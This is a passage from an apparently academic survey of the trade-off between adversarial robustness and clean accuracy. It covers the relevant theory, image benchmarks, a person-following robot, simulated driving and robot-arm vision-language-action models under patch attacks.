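A cleverer classifier might combine the two kinds of feature, but the main theorem limits what any classifier can achieve. If its clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, its robust accuracy is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an attacker with a budget of at least $2\eta$. (Here $\delta$ is an error rate, not a change to the input.) With $p = 0.95$, the fraction is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%, which the strong feature reaches on its own.

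To see why, sort the inputs by whether the strong feature points to the same label as the weak ones. Without an attack, they agree 95% of the time. Let $e_A$ be the classifier's error rate on inputs where they agree, and $e_D$ its error rate where they disagree. Then

$$\text{clean error} = p\,e_A + (1-p)\,e_D.$$

The attack reverses the weak features and leaves the label alone, so agreement becomes disagreement and the other way round. Without an attack, the weak features always come from the correct label's distribution. Under attack they always come from the wrong one. An answer that was right for a given kind of input is now wrong, and an answer that was wrong is now right:

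$$\text{accuracy under this attack} = (1-p)\,e_A + p\,e_D.$$

A classifier with 1% clean error can be wrong on at most a fifth of the disagreeing inputs, because $0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.01$. Making those errors gives it an accuracy of $0.95 \times 0.2 = 19\%$ under attack. Making the same 1% of errors on agreeing inputs would improve that accuracy much less.

The theorem covers every classifier, whatever its size, and holds even with unlimited data, but it depends on the attacker's budget. If the attacker can change each number by only 0.05, the average of the weak features is still right about 93% of the time under attack, and the conflict nearly disappears.

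### Non-robust features in real images

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in MNIST, using linear classifiers that tell 5s from 7s. Standard training gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label. Adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation was below a threshold, which depended on the attack budget. Standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels was enough to produce a robust classifier. Adding pixels with weaker correlations made it more accurate but less robust.

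Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, extended the idea to deep networks. They argue that standard image datasets contain many non-robust features, patterns that predict the label well but that people can't interpret and attackers can easily change. In one experiment, they altered images to make a network choose a particular class, then labelled each image with that class. The only useful clues to the new labels were the non-robust features that the attack had added. A network trained on these images still did well on ordinary ones.

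This account of adversarial examples is probably incomplete. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples don't use non-robust features and instead exploit blind spots in one particular network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still explains the trade-off with the work of Tsipras and of Ilyas.

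Prach and Lampert (2024) tested how well a network can classify CIFAR-10 images from their faint patterns alone in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. They split each image into 3,072 principal components, which are fixed patterns ordered by how much the images vary along them. Removing the first 512 left only about 2% of the variation, yet a standard network trained on the rest reached about 85% test accuracy. The last 1,024 components hold only 0.02% of the variation, too little for any robust classifier to use. A standard network still reached 39% accuracy using only those components, compared with 10% for guessing.

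So CIFAR-10 contains features that help a standard classifier and are useless to a robust one. That alone doesn't make the conflict unavoidable, because the stronger features may contain the same information in a form that is harder to learn. In the two-feature problem, a classifier that uses only the strong feature can't exceed 95% accuracy, but nobody knows what the limit is for photographs.

### Too little data

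If the strong features are sufficient but hard to learn, more training data should reduce the loss of clean accuracy. Experiments have given conflicting results. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on parts of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. With few images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, especially on MNIST. As they added images, the gain shrank and then became a loss. Their explanation is that attacked images act as extra training data when data is scarce. Once there is enough data for a standard network to learn the non-robust features, a robust network is at a disadvantage. On all of CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 92.2% with standard training, and 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6% with adversarial training at budgets of 2, 4 and 8 out of 255.

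Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, found the opposite trend on CIFAR-10, where the gap between standard and adversarial training shrank as the training set grew. On MNIST, adversarial training did better than standard training with few images and equally well with many. They attributed the difference from the earlier MNIST result to better initial weights. Later CIFAR-10 records partly support the trend they found, since extra images have narrowed the gap but not closed it.

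#### Why robustness needs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a problem in which inputs with one label cluster around a point $\theta$ and inputs with the other cluster around $-\theta$. A single training example can be enough to produce an accurate classifier, whose weights are that example multiplied by its label.

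Suppose there are 10,000 input numbers, every entry of $\theta$ is $1$ or $-1$, and the noise in each number has a standard deviation of 5. The score of a new input is then about 10,000 on the correct side, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is almost always right. But most of each weight is noise from the one training example, and the sizes of the weights add up to about 40,700. An attacker who can change each input number by up to 0.5 can lower the score by half of that, about 20,000, and make the classifier almost always wrong. Averaging 100 examples removes most of the noise. The sizes of the weights then add up to about 10,100, so the attacker can lower the score by only about 5,000, and the classifier is almost always right with or without an attack.

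In the result that Carmon and colleagues built on, the number of examples needed grows roughly as $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$, and Schmidt and colleagues proved that no training method can do much better. This explains why robust accuracy is low when data is scarce, but not why clean accuracy falls. Tsipras and colleagues point out that this problem has a classifier that is both accurate and robust when data is unlimited, so it lacks the conflict found in their own problem.

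#### How correct extra examples can do harm

Raghunathan and colleagues gave an example in 2019 in which the effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy depends on the number of training examples. Almost all inputs are whole numbers, and the correct output is the input rounded to the nearest whole number. A straight line fits these inputs well and takes few examples to learn. Adversarial training also requires the output to stay the same when the input shifts slightly, so the learned function has to be flat around every training point. With few examples, this produces an irregular staircase that is wrong between the training points, but with many examples the function becomes the true staircase and is more accurate than the straight line. If the correct output is the same for every input, the robust function is also the simple one, and adversarial training helps with any number of examples.

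*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows the effect in a second example, a linear model with three weights. The true weights are $(1, 0, 1)$, and the training data is the single input $(0, 0, 1)$, whose correct output is 1. Many sets of weights fit this example, and standard training picks the smallest, $(0, 0, 1)$. Suppose we add an altered input, $(1, 1, 0)$, whose correct output is also 1. The smallest weights that fit both inputs are $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$. The first weight has moved towards its true value of 1, but the second has moved away from its true value of 0.

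Whether that helps depends on the inputs the model will receive. If the two input numbers have equal variance, the average squared error falls from 1 to 0.5. If the second has 10 times the variance of the first, the error rises from 1 to $0.25 + 10 \times 0.25 = 2.75$. The extra example was correct, but the model got worse on ordinary inputs because it incorrectly filled in what the training data left undetermined.

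Robust self-training, the method that Carmon and colleagues used with unlabelled photographs, fixes this problem. Among all the weights that fit both examples, it picks those whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the standard model's. In the example with the larger variance, these weights are about $(0.91, 0.09, 1)$, and the error drops to 0.09. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for linear models with noiseless outputs and unlimited unlabelled data, the method never has a higher clean error than standard training, and attacks don't raise its error.

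Deep networks do not get the full benefit. On CIFAR-10, adding robust self-training to PGD training raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points, to 91.8%, still 4.6 points below a standard network given the same unlabelled images. The result also depends on the type of attack. With small rotations and shifts of the image, adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%.

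#### When more data is not enough

Learning a robust classifier can take far more data than is practical. Prach and Lampert construct problems with one faint feature that always reveals the label and several strong features that determine the label through an arbitrary rule. A classifier that uses the faint feature gets 100% clean accuracy. A robust classifier has to learn the rule, which amounts to memorising a table with one row for each combination of strong features. With 1,000 training examples, their construction uses 16 strong features, each $+1$ or $-1$, so the table has 65,536 rows and the examples cover at most 1,000 of them. A perfect robust classifier exists, but no training method gets above 51% robust accuracy on average.

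They then tested whether CIFAR-10 behaves like this. They removed the middle principal components from the images, keeping only the 16 strongest and those after the first 512. A standard network reached 86% test accuracy on these images, but a robust one reached only 35%. Robust networks could fit the strongest components on the training images but generalized poorly from them to new images. On the complete images, each doubling of the training set added about 5 points of guaranteed robust accuracy. These results are good evidence that a shortage of data is a large part of the problem on CIFAR-10, though they concern robust accuracy more than the loss of clean accuracy.

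In other constructed problems, adversarial training loses a fixed amount of clean accuracy even with infinite data, except in a special case, according to a theorem in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026). Like the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, this one applies to a chosen distribution, so it doesn't settle whether the conflict is unavoidable for photographs.

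### Are the classes far enough apart?

If two photographs from different classes were less than $2\epsilon$ apart, an attacker could turn both into the same image, and no classifier could be right about both. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether this happens in four datasets. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, they measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from every image to the nearest training image of a different class.

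| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Reduced ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Excluding a handful of duplicated or very noisy images, every distance is more than twice the budget. Yang and colleagues also proved that if all possible images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and resists every attack with a budget up to $r$. They conclude that the conflict is not inherent in image classification, and that the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues is unrealistic because its classes overlap.

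The measurements don't fully support that conclusion, because the theorem is about all possible images and the distances were measured only on samples. If you draw 50,000 examples from the two-feature problem, the closest two with different labels will still differ by about 3 in at least one of their 900 weak features. That is about 15 times the budget of 0.2, a wider separation than CIFAR-10 has. The two-feature problem would therefore pass this test, yet no classifier for it is both highly accurate and robust. Points in a high-dimensional space are usually far apart, even when their classes overlap. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't guarantee perfect accuracy on new images, but they expect high accuracy because close pairs are so rare in the test sets.

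Human vision may be better evidence. Raghunathan and colleagues, and Prach and Lampert, argue that people recognise photographs accurately and don't notice small changes, so an accurate and robust classifier must exist. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps because they use brittle features that people ignore. A network that gave up those features might become as robust as a person but lose its advantage in accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would classify about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, which fits this reply. Their estimate suggests that robust classifiers can improve a lot, but not that one can match the 99.5% clean accuracy of the best standard network.

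Yang and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on the distances. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.8% of the unaltered training images but only 83.5% of the test images, a gap of 16 points, compared with 6 for a standard network. They then added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it memorises less. On the house numbers, this raised one TRADES network's clean accuracy from about 92% to 94% and its robust accuracy from 54% to 62%. On CIFAR-10, it raised the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy by 1.7 points but didn't improve its robust accuracy. At least some of the loss therefore comes from how people train robust networks and is avoidable.

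### Are the networks too small?

A robust classifier has to be smooth, in the sense that its output changes little when its input changes little. The Lipschitz constant measures this: it is the largest possible change in a function's output per unit of change in its input. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that smooth fitting takes a much larger network than fitting alone. For $n$ training examples with $d$ numbers each, and a network with $p$ weights, the Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of

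$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

A network can fit the examples with about $n$ weights, but its Lipschitz constant is then around $\sqrt{d}$. Keeping the constant near 1 takes about $nd$ weights.

The proof is a counting argument. In many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, a property related to isoperimetry. Such a function is unlikely to fit random labels, which vary from input to input. The probability that a given function with Lipschitz constant $L$ fits all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ weights can represent roughly $e^p$ distinct functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

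The theorem assumes isoperimetry, some noise in the labels, and a network that fits the training data more closely than the noise justifies. Bubeck and Sellke also tried to apply it to real images, in a calculation they call highly speculative. They replaced the number of pixels with a much smaller estimate of how many independent ways the images vary. By this calculation, MNIST requires 1 to 10 million weights. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy rose sharply from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached 95% at around 3 million. The same calculation gave 10 to 100 billion weights for ImageNet, about a hundred times as many as the robust networks of the time had.

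*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that fewer weights, about $n$, may be enough for some other distributions. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), later work has extended the law to the losses that classifiers commonly use. But these results concern fitting the training data, and Bubeck and Sellke describe the link to performance on new images as an open problem.

On CIFAR-10, network size does not seem to be the main obstacle. In the 2019 comparison by Raghunathan and colleagues, the adversarially trained network correctly classified every training image under attack, but fewer than half of the test images under attack. Prach and Lampert built networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and these also fit the training set robustly. They add that this shows only that the networks are large enough for the current amount of data, and that much larger training sets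 would need larger networks. Bartoldson and colleagues also got better results from a smaller network trained on more images.

Network size also matters if a model is too small or simple to represent a robust classifier that does exist. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, removed this limit by allowing classifiers of any shape. They compared the decision boundary of the best robust classifier with that of the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible clean error. The two boundaries are at most a constant times $\epsilon$ apart if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ apart if it has corners. The theorem assumes that the data have a continuous density and that one label becomes clearly more likely with distance from the boundary.

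The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers all classifiers, although Morris and colleagues describe it as limited to linear ones when they contrast it with their own result. The two results are compatible, partly because the strong feature takes only two values and so has no continuous density. Another reason is that Morris and colleagues bound a distance between boundaries, and a short distance can still mean many errors. In the two-feature problem, changing each weak feature by just 0.1 is enough to bring the average of the weak features to zero for a typical input.

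### Does the definition demand wrong answers?

A robust answer has to be correct as well as stable, and *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) also adopts this condition. The usual definition assumes that the correct answer for the original input is correct for every input in the $\epsilon$-ball.

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* that this requirement causes the conflict. Suppose that half of all inputs at a point $x$ are cats, and that 70% are cats at a point $x'$ within the budget. A perfectly accurate model would output 0.5 at $x$ and 0.7 at $x'$. But the usual objective penalises the model for any output other than 0.5 at $x'$, because $x'$ lies in the ball around $x$. It therefore treats the correct output of 0.7 as an error, and adversarial training produces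 a model whose outputs change too little between nearby inputs.

They propose to compare the model at each altered input with the true probabilities at that same input:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big]}_{\text{usual robust error}} \qquad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x')\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big]}_{\text{self-consistent robust error}}$$

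Here $p$ is the true probability of each label, $p_\theta$ is the model's estimate, and KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A model that outputs the true probabilities everywhere has a self-consistent error of zero, so accuracy and robustness no longer conflict. In a test on 60,000 examples, each with a single number as input, the new objective brought the model close to the true probabilities, but the usual one did not.

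For photographs the true probabilities are unknown, so nobody can minimise the new error directly. Pang and colleagues proved that if the measure of difference behaves like a distance, the new error and the usual one differ by at most a constant $C$, the average amount by which the true probabilities change within a ball. Reducing the usual error therefore helps at first, but pushing it below $C$ makes the model too flat. Based on this analysis, they replaced KL with a squared difference in existing training methods, and their networks were among the best on RobustBench at the time. This is evidence that the new training objective is useful, but it doesn't show that the definition causes most of the loss of accuracy on photographs.

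In the two-feature problem, the new definition removes the conflict by changing which answer counts as correct. Suppose a typical input has label $+1$ and a strong feature of $+1$, and an attacker shifts the average of its weak features from $0.1$ to $-0.1$. Among unattacked inputs with these values, fewer than one in a million have the label $+1$. The self-consistent definition therefore makes $-1$ the right answer, and a classifier that relies on the weak features makes no mistake. This is reasonable if the attack has turned one thing into another, as with the CIFAR-10 images that people also misclassified. But if an altered picture of a stop sign still looks like a stop sign to every driver, a classifier that changes its answer because of the altered pixels is wrong, regardless of the statistics of unaltered pictures.

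## Mobile robots and simulated driving: a small accuracy loss becomes a failed task

A classifier's mistakes matter more when a machine acts on them. Lechner and colleagues studied this in 2021 on their person-following robot, which uses two networks trained on labelled examples rather than reward. One classifies gestures to switch the following mode on or off. The other drives the robot using LiDAR scans, each a list of 541 distances measured by laser.

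### Misread gestures

The gesture classifier was a ResNet50, a standard image network, pretrained on ImageNet. Lechner and colleagues fine-tuned only its last few layers on their 1,825 gesture pictures, using FGSM attacks with a budget of 1 or 2 out of 255. They then tested the robot in seven scenarios, such as driving out of a garage, facing direct sunlight or following someone in a surgical mask, and counted the misread gestures that wrongly switched its mode.

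| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on attacked training images | Wrong mode switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 98.4% | 99.7% | 2 |
| 1 | 92.8% | 52.0% | 2 |
| 2 | 71.9% | 32.5% | 18 |

An accuracy loss of 5.6 points did not affect the robot, but a loss of 26.5 points led to nine times as many wrong switches. The robot classifies a stream of images, so it has many chances to make a mistake in a single run.

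The third column makes the 18 errors hard to interpret. There are three gesture classes, so a network that always gave the most common answer would get at least a third of the training images right, even under attack. The network trained with a budget of 2 scored below that. It had lost a quarter of its clean accuracy and gained almost no robustness, even on the images it had trained on. This is probably because the earlier layers were frozen after standard training, so they passed the effect of the attack on to the few layers that could still change. The result shows that this way of training failed, but it gives little evidence of how much ordinary performance a properly robust gesture classifier would lose.

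### A driving rule with a guarantee

For the LiDAR network, Lechner and colleagues wanted a guarantee that the robot would never drive forward into something right in front of it. They generalised adversarial training to what they call safety-domain training. A safety domain $D_j$ is a whole region of possible inputs with a label $z_j$ that has to hold everywhere in it. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \max_{x \in D_j} L(\theta, x, z_j)\Big].$$

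The first term is the ordinary loss on the $n$ training examples. The second is the worst loss in each of the $k$ domains, weighted by $\lambda$. Dropping the first term and using the $\epsilon$-balls around the training inputs as the domains gives ordinary adversarial training. For the robot, each domain contained every scan in which something was less than 20 cm away in a particular direction ahead, and the label allowed the robot to stay or reverse but not to move forward.

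PGD can miss the worst input in such a region, so it can't give a guarantee. Lechner and colleagues used interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values that each part of the network can take. Suppose one unit computes $2a - b$, where the distance $a$ is between 0 and 0.2 m and the distance $b$ is between 0 and 3 m. Its output must lie between $-3$ and $0.4$. The method uses such ranges to compute the ranges for the next layer, and continues up to the scores for the seven commands. If the highest possible score for every forward command is below the lowest possible score for "stay", no scan in the region can make the robot drive forward.

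The ranges are often wider than necessary. If one unit outputs $x$, another outputs $-x$, and $x$ lies between 0 and 1, their sum is always 0, but the method only establishes that it lies between $-1$ and $1$. The network therefore has to satisfy a stricter rule than its designers intended.

They trained networks at three safety levels, each covering more scans than the one before, and tested them in seven driving scenarios:

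| Safety level | Scans in which the robot must not drive forward | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No rule (standard training) | 98.8% | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| 1 | Three neighbouring distances under 20 cm, the rest up to 3 m | 99.7% | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| 2 | One distance under 20 cm, the rest up to 3 m | 97.1% | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| 3 | One distance under 20 cm, the rest up to 4 m | 57.3% | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

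Validation accuracy is clean accuracy on 570 scans kept out of training. At level 1, this accuracy fell by 7.9 points, and the robot could no longer get around a group of boxes or through a narrow hallway. At level 2, the robot also failed to pass through a gate. The standard network got the robot past all the obstacles, but an attacker could make it drive forward with a large object 10 cm ahead. The attacker could not make the other networks do this.

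At levels 1 and 2, the networks fitted their training scans about as well as the standard network did but were less accurate on new scans. There were only 2,705 training scans, so too little data is a plausible cause, as it is for photographs.

The level 3 network seems to have failed in a different way. It probably learned never to drive forward, which satisfies the safety rule completely but makes the robot useless. The seven commands are about equally common in the data, and three of them move the robot forward. A network that never chose those three but got everything else right would score 4/7, or 57.1%, and the level 3 network scored 57.3% on its training scans. The level 3 rule differs from the level 2 rule only in letting the other distances reach 4 m instead of 3 m. That widens all the ranges, so part of the damage may come from the proof method rather than the safety requirement.

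### Three kinds of error and a theorem about them

Lechner and colleagues argue that accuracy alone is a poor guide to how a robot will behave, because the same number of errors can be harmless or disastrous depending on where they fall. They define three kinds, each relative to a threshold $\eta$ above which a loss counts as an error:

- A transient error is a single input with a loss above $\eta$, while all other inputs within a distance $\epsilon$ have a loss below it. An example would be one misread camera frame in a long sequence.
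- A systematic error is a loss above $\eta$ on every input, as with a controller that always steers too far to the left.
- A conditional error is an average loss above $\eta$ on one set of inputs and below $\eta$ on the rest. A robot that drives badly only near obstacles makes errors of this kind.

Their theorem says that safety-domain training tends to cause conditional errors. If $D$ is the union of all the safety domains, the trained network satisfies

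$$\mathbb{E}\big[L \mid x \in D\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[L \mid x \notin D\big],$$

meaning that its average loss is at least as high outside the domains as inside them. The proof compares both sides with a number $\delta$, the safety threshold at which training may stop. Inside the domains, the loss is at most $\delta$ because training continues until the worst case is that low. Outside them, it is at least $\delta$, because Lechner and colleagues assume that $\delta$ is no higher than the training loss and that the training loss is no higher than the loss on new data.

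Most of the conclusion is already in the assumptions. The proof also has a gap. The theorem assumes that the total training loss, including the safety term, is at least $\delta$, but the proof requires the ordinary loss alone to be at least $\delta$. If $\delta = 0.10$, an ordinary loss of 0.06 and a safety term of 0.05 satisfy the theorem's assumption but not the proof's requirement.

More seriously, the theorem compares one network's loss in two regions, but doesn't compare that network with a standard one. Suppose a standard network has a loss of 0.3 everywhere, and safety-domain training lowers it to 0.1 inside the domains and leaves it at 0.3 outside. The inequality holds, even though the loss hasn't risen anywhere. The theorem therefore can't show that safety training causes errors.

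Lechner and colleagues then argue that the added errors should lie just outside the domains. They assume that training on one input doesn't affect the network's performance on distant inputs, and that retraining by itself adds no errors. If the added errors can be neither inside the domains nor far from them, they must lie near the border. But the network uses the same weights for all inputs, so there is no general reason for the effects to stay local.

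The robot's behaviour is better evidence than the theorem. At levels 1 and 2, it failed only while driving forward, which is where the border of the rule lies, and the stricter networks failed in every scenario where the level 1 network did. This pattern fits conditional errors. The gesture classifier's mistakes were spread over all seven scenarios, which Lechner and colleagues take as a sign of transient errors. This evidence is weaker, because they define a transient error as one whose neighbouring inputs are all classified correctly, and a count of errors per scenario can't show whether they were.

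### Simulated driving in familiar and unfamiliar conditions

A year later, Lechner, Amini, Rus and Henzinger asked whether newer techniques would change the verdict, and trained more than 430 networks to find out. In one experiment, a network learned to predict the curvature of the road from a camera image, using recordings of a human driver. It then steered a car in a simulator built from recorded drives, where leaving the road counted as a crash. The training data came from summer and winter. The tests used new summer and winter recordings, plus autumn and night recordings, which were unlike anything in training. The table shows crashes per 100 runs for three types of network, with no attack under way:

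| Network | Training budget | Summer | Winter | Autumn | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional (440,000 weights) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 36 |
| | 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 78 |
| | 8 | 12 | 51 | 85 | 87 |
| Large convolutional (7.7 million) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 52 |
| | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 90 |
| | 8 | 19 | 20 | 86 | 94 |
| Vision transformer (2 million) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 68 |
| | 1 | 0 | 2 | 43 | 69 |
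| | 8 | 4 | 5 | 78 | 64 |

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another, while a convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image. In familiar conditions, the transformer lost little performance from adversarial training, with 9 crashes in 200 runs at the largest budget. The large convolutional network also did much better than the small one at most budgets. At a budget of 7, for example, it had 13 winter crashes, compared with 40 for the small one.

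Neither design helped in autumn. Training with a budget of 1, a change nobody would notice, raised the transformer's crashes from 0 to 43, although it still drove almost perfectly in summer and winter. A test on data like the training data would have missed nearly all of this loss in performance. This may be the effect that Raghunathan and colleagues found in their linear example, where requiring stability changed the model's behavior in directions that the training data did not constrain. The night runs are harder to interpret because the standard networks already crashed so often.

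Two changes that required less computation led to more crashes. Smooth activation functions, which had improved robustness on image benchmarks, raised the small network's summer crashes at budget 8 from 12 to 77. A stronger penalty on large weights raised them from 12 to 31.

### Larger networks and perturbed weights

The same researchers returned to the gesture task with 2,029 pictures, this time training all the layers. They also photographed a separate test set of 459 images to approximate real use. They trained each network five times and attacked it with an iterated version of FGSM at a budget of 8.

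Some of these networks used adversarial weight perturbation, a method that Wu, Xia and Wang introduced in 2020. It attacks the weights as well as the inputs:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|v\| \le \gamma\|\theta\|}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta + v,\, x + \delta,\, y)\Big].$$

In each step, the trainer alters the images, then shifts the weights by a small amount $v$ in the direction that raises the loss most. The constant $\gamma$ limits the size of $v$ relative to that of the weights. The trainer computes the gradient at the shifted weights but applies the update to the original ones. This favours weights for which the loss stays low under small changes, and models with such weights tend to resist attacks better on new images.

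| Network | Training | Clean accuracy (test set) | Robust accuracy (validation set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (22 million weights) | Standard | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| ResNet50 (24 million) | Standard | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet50 | Budget 2 | 76.0% | 55.3% |
| ResNet50 | Budget 8 | 51.8% | 60.7% |
| Large transformer (304 million) | Standard | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| Large transformer | Budget 2 | 89.6% | 67.1% |
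| Large transformer | Budget 8 | 47.2% | 58.0% |
| Large transformer | Budget 8, perturbed weights | 88.9% | 89.7% |

(Robust accuracy can exceed clean accuracy here only because the two columns use different images.)

This time ResNet50 became far more robust than in 2021, which supports the suspicion that adjusting only the last layers had harmed the earlier network. But clean accuracy still fell by 17.5 points at a budget of 2. At a budget of 8, the larger ResNets scored about 41.7% on the test set, with almost no variation between runs. The "idle" gesture makes up 41.4% of that set, so these networks were probably giving the same answer for every picture, as small MNIST networks did when Mądry and colleagues trained them against PGD. If so, their robust accuracy of about 44% is not evidence of robustness, because it is close to the share of idle pictures in the data.

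Weight perturbation didn't restore the accuracy of those ResNets at a budget of 8, but the large transformer trained with it reached 88.9% clean accuracy, compared with 85.9% with standard training. That gain could be chance, since both figures varied by about 3 points between runs. For an engineer, the fairer comparison is with the best standard network of any kind, the small transformer, which was 5.2 points more accurate than the robust network.

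In the 2023 version of their study, Lechner, Amini, Rus and Henzinger conclude that the loss of accuracy outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. That is hard to reconcile with the results for their best transformer, which lost 5 points of clean accuracy and gained 89 points of robust accuracy. By these figures, it would make fewer mistakes than the small standard transformer if attackers altered more than about one image in 18. The standard network is still better for a robot that nobody attacks. The robust accuracy figure may also be too high, because the iterated attack was fairly weak. The large standard transformer still scored 20.8% against it, whereas standard networks on CIFAR-10 score essentially zero against stronger attacks.

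It is also uncertain how much 5 points of accuracy affect the robot's performance. The researchers estimate that the gesture classifier needs more than 90% validation accuracy to work acceptably. But the 2021 trials showed only that 92.8% was enough and 71.9% was not, so the threshold could be anywhere in between.

Their pessimism is easier to defend for the LiDAR controller. Using 16 times as many weights raised validation accuracy at safety level 2 only from 76.3% to 78.5%, although Bubeck and Sellke's theorem had given reason to hope that larger networks would help. Accuracy with standard training rose about as much, so the gap between the two training methods stayed at nearly 7 points.

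### Robot arms that follow written instructions

More recent tests use vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output the movements of a robot arm. These models start from networks trained on huge collections of images and text, and are then trained mostly to imitate recorded demonstrations. The usual test is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as moving objects to given places. On these tasks, adversarial training has reduced ordinary performance much less than it did in the Lechner studies.

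Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, attacked such models with a patch that covers about 5% of the camera image and can contain any pattern. They then retrained only the visual encoder $E$, the part that turns an image into numbers for the rest of the model:

$$\min_{E}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|E(x) - E_0(x)\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|E(x_{\text{patch}}) - E_0(x)\|^2\Big].$$

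Here $E_0$ is the original encoder. The first term keeps the new encoder's output on ordinary images close to the original's, and the second pulls its output on patched images towards the same target. The objective thus protects clean performance directly, much as TRADES does with its accuracy term. On the OpenVLA model, the average failure rate without an attack rose only from 25.3% to 26.8%, while the rate under attack fell from 100% to 66%.

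Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, applied the same method to three models. The table shows success rates on two groups of tasks. OpenVLA has one camera. The other two models each have two, and the attacker could alter both.

| Model and tasks | No attack, before | No attack, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, varied goals | 79.2% | 77.2% | 0.0% | 60.4% |
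| OpenVLA, long tasks | 53.8% | 51.0% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, varied goals | 97.2% | 96.4% | 22.2% | 96.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, long tasks | 93.2% | 92.6% | 10.0% | 85.2% |
| π0, varied goals | 93.8% | 92.2% | 49.6% | 89.4% |
| π0, long tasks | 81.0% | 78.6% | 32.8% | 72.6% |

Retraining lowers the share of whole tasks completed without an attack by 0.6 to 2.8 points. But the protection is narrower than it looks in the last column. The attacker there uses one patch for all images, which is weaker than a separate change for each. When Zhang and colleagues designed new patches against the retrained OpenVLA-OFT, its success on long tasks dropped from 85.2% to 43.8%. Against a different kind of patch, the retrained OpenVLA succeeded in less than 3% of attempts. Another training method resisted both kinds, with 73% to 75% success on the varied goals, and lowered success without an attack by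 only 0.2 points there.

In tests on a real robot arm, a printed patch cut average success across four tasks from 68.0% to 20.3%, and adversarial retraining brought it back to 48.5%. The paper reports no trials of the retrained arm without the patch, so the effect of retraining on the arm's ordinary performance is unknown.

Retraining a walking robot against one attack can also leave it vulnerable to others. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024) describes a four-legged robot whose controller had been trained mainly against pushes from the front and back. After the controller was retrained against an adversary that pushed the robot over to the left, the robot still fell when a new adversary pushed it to the right.

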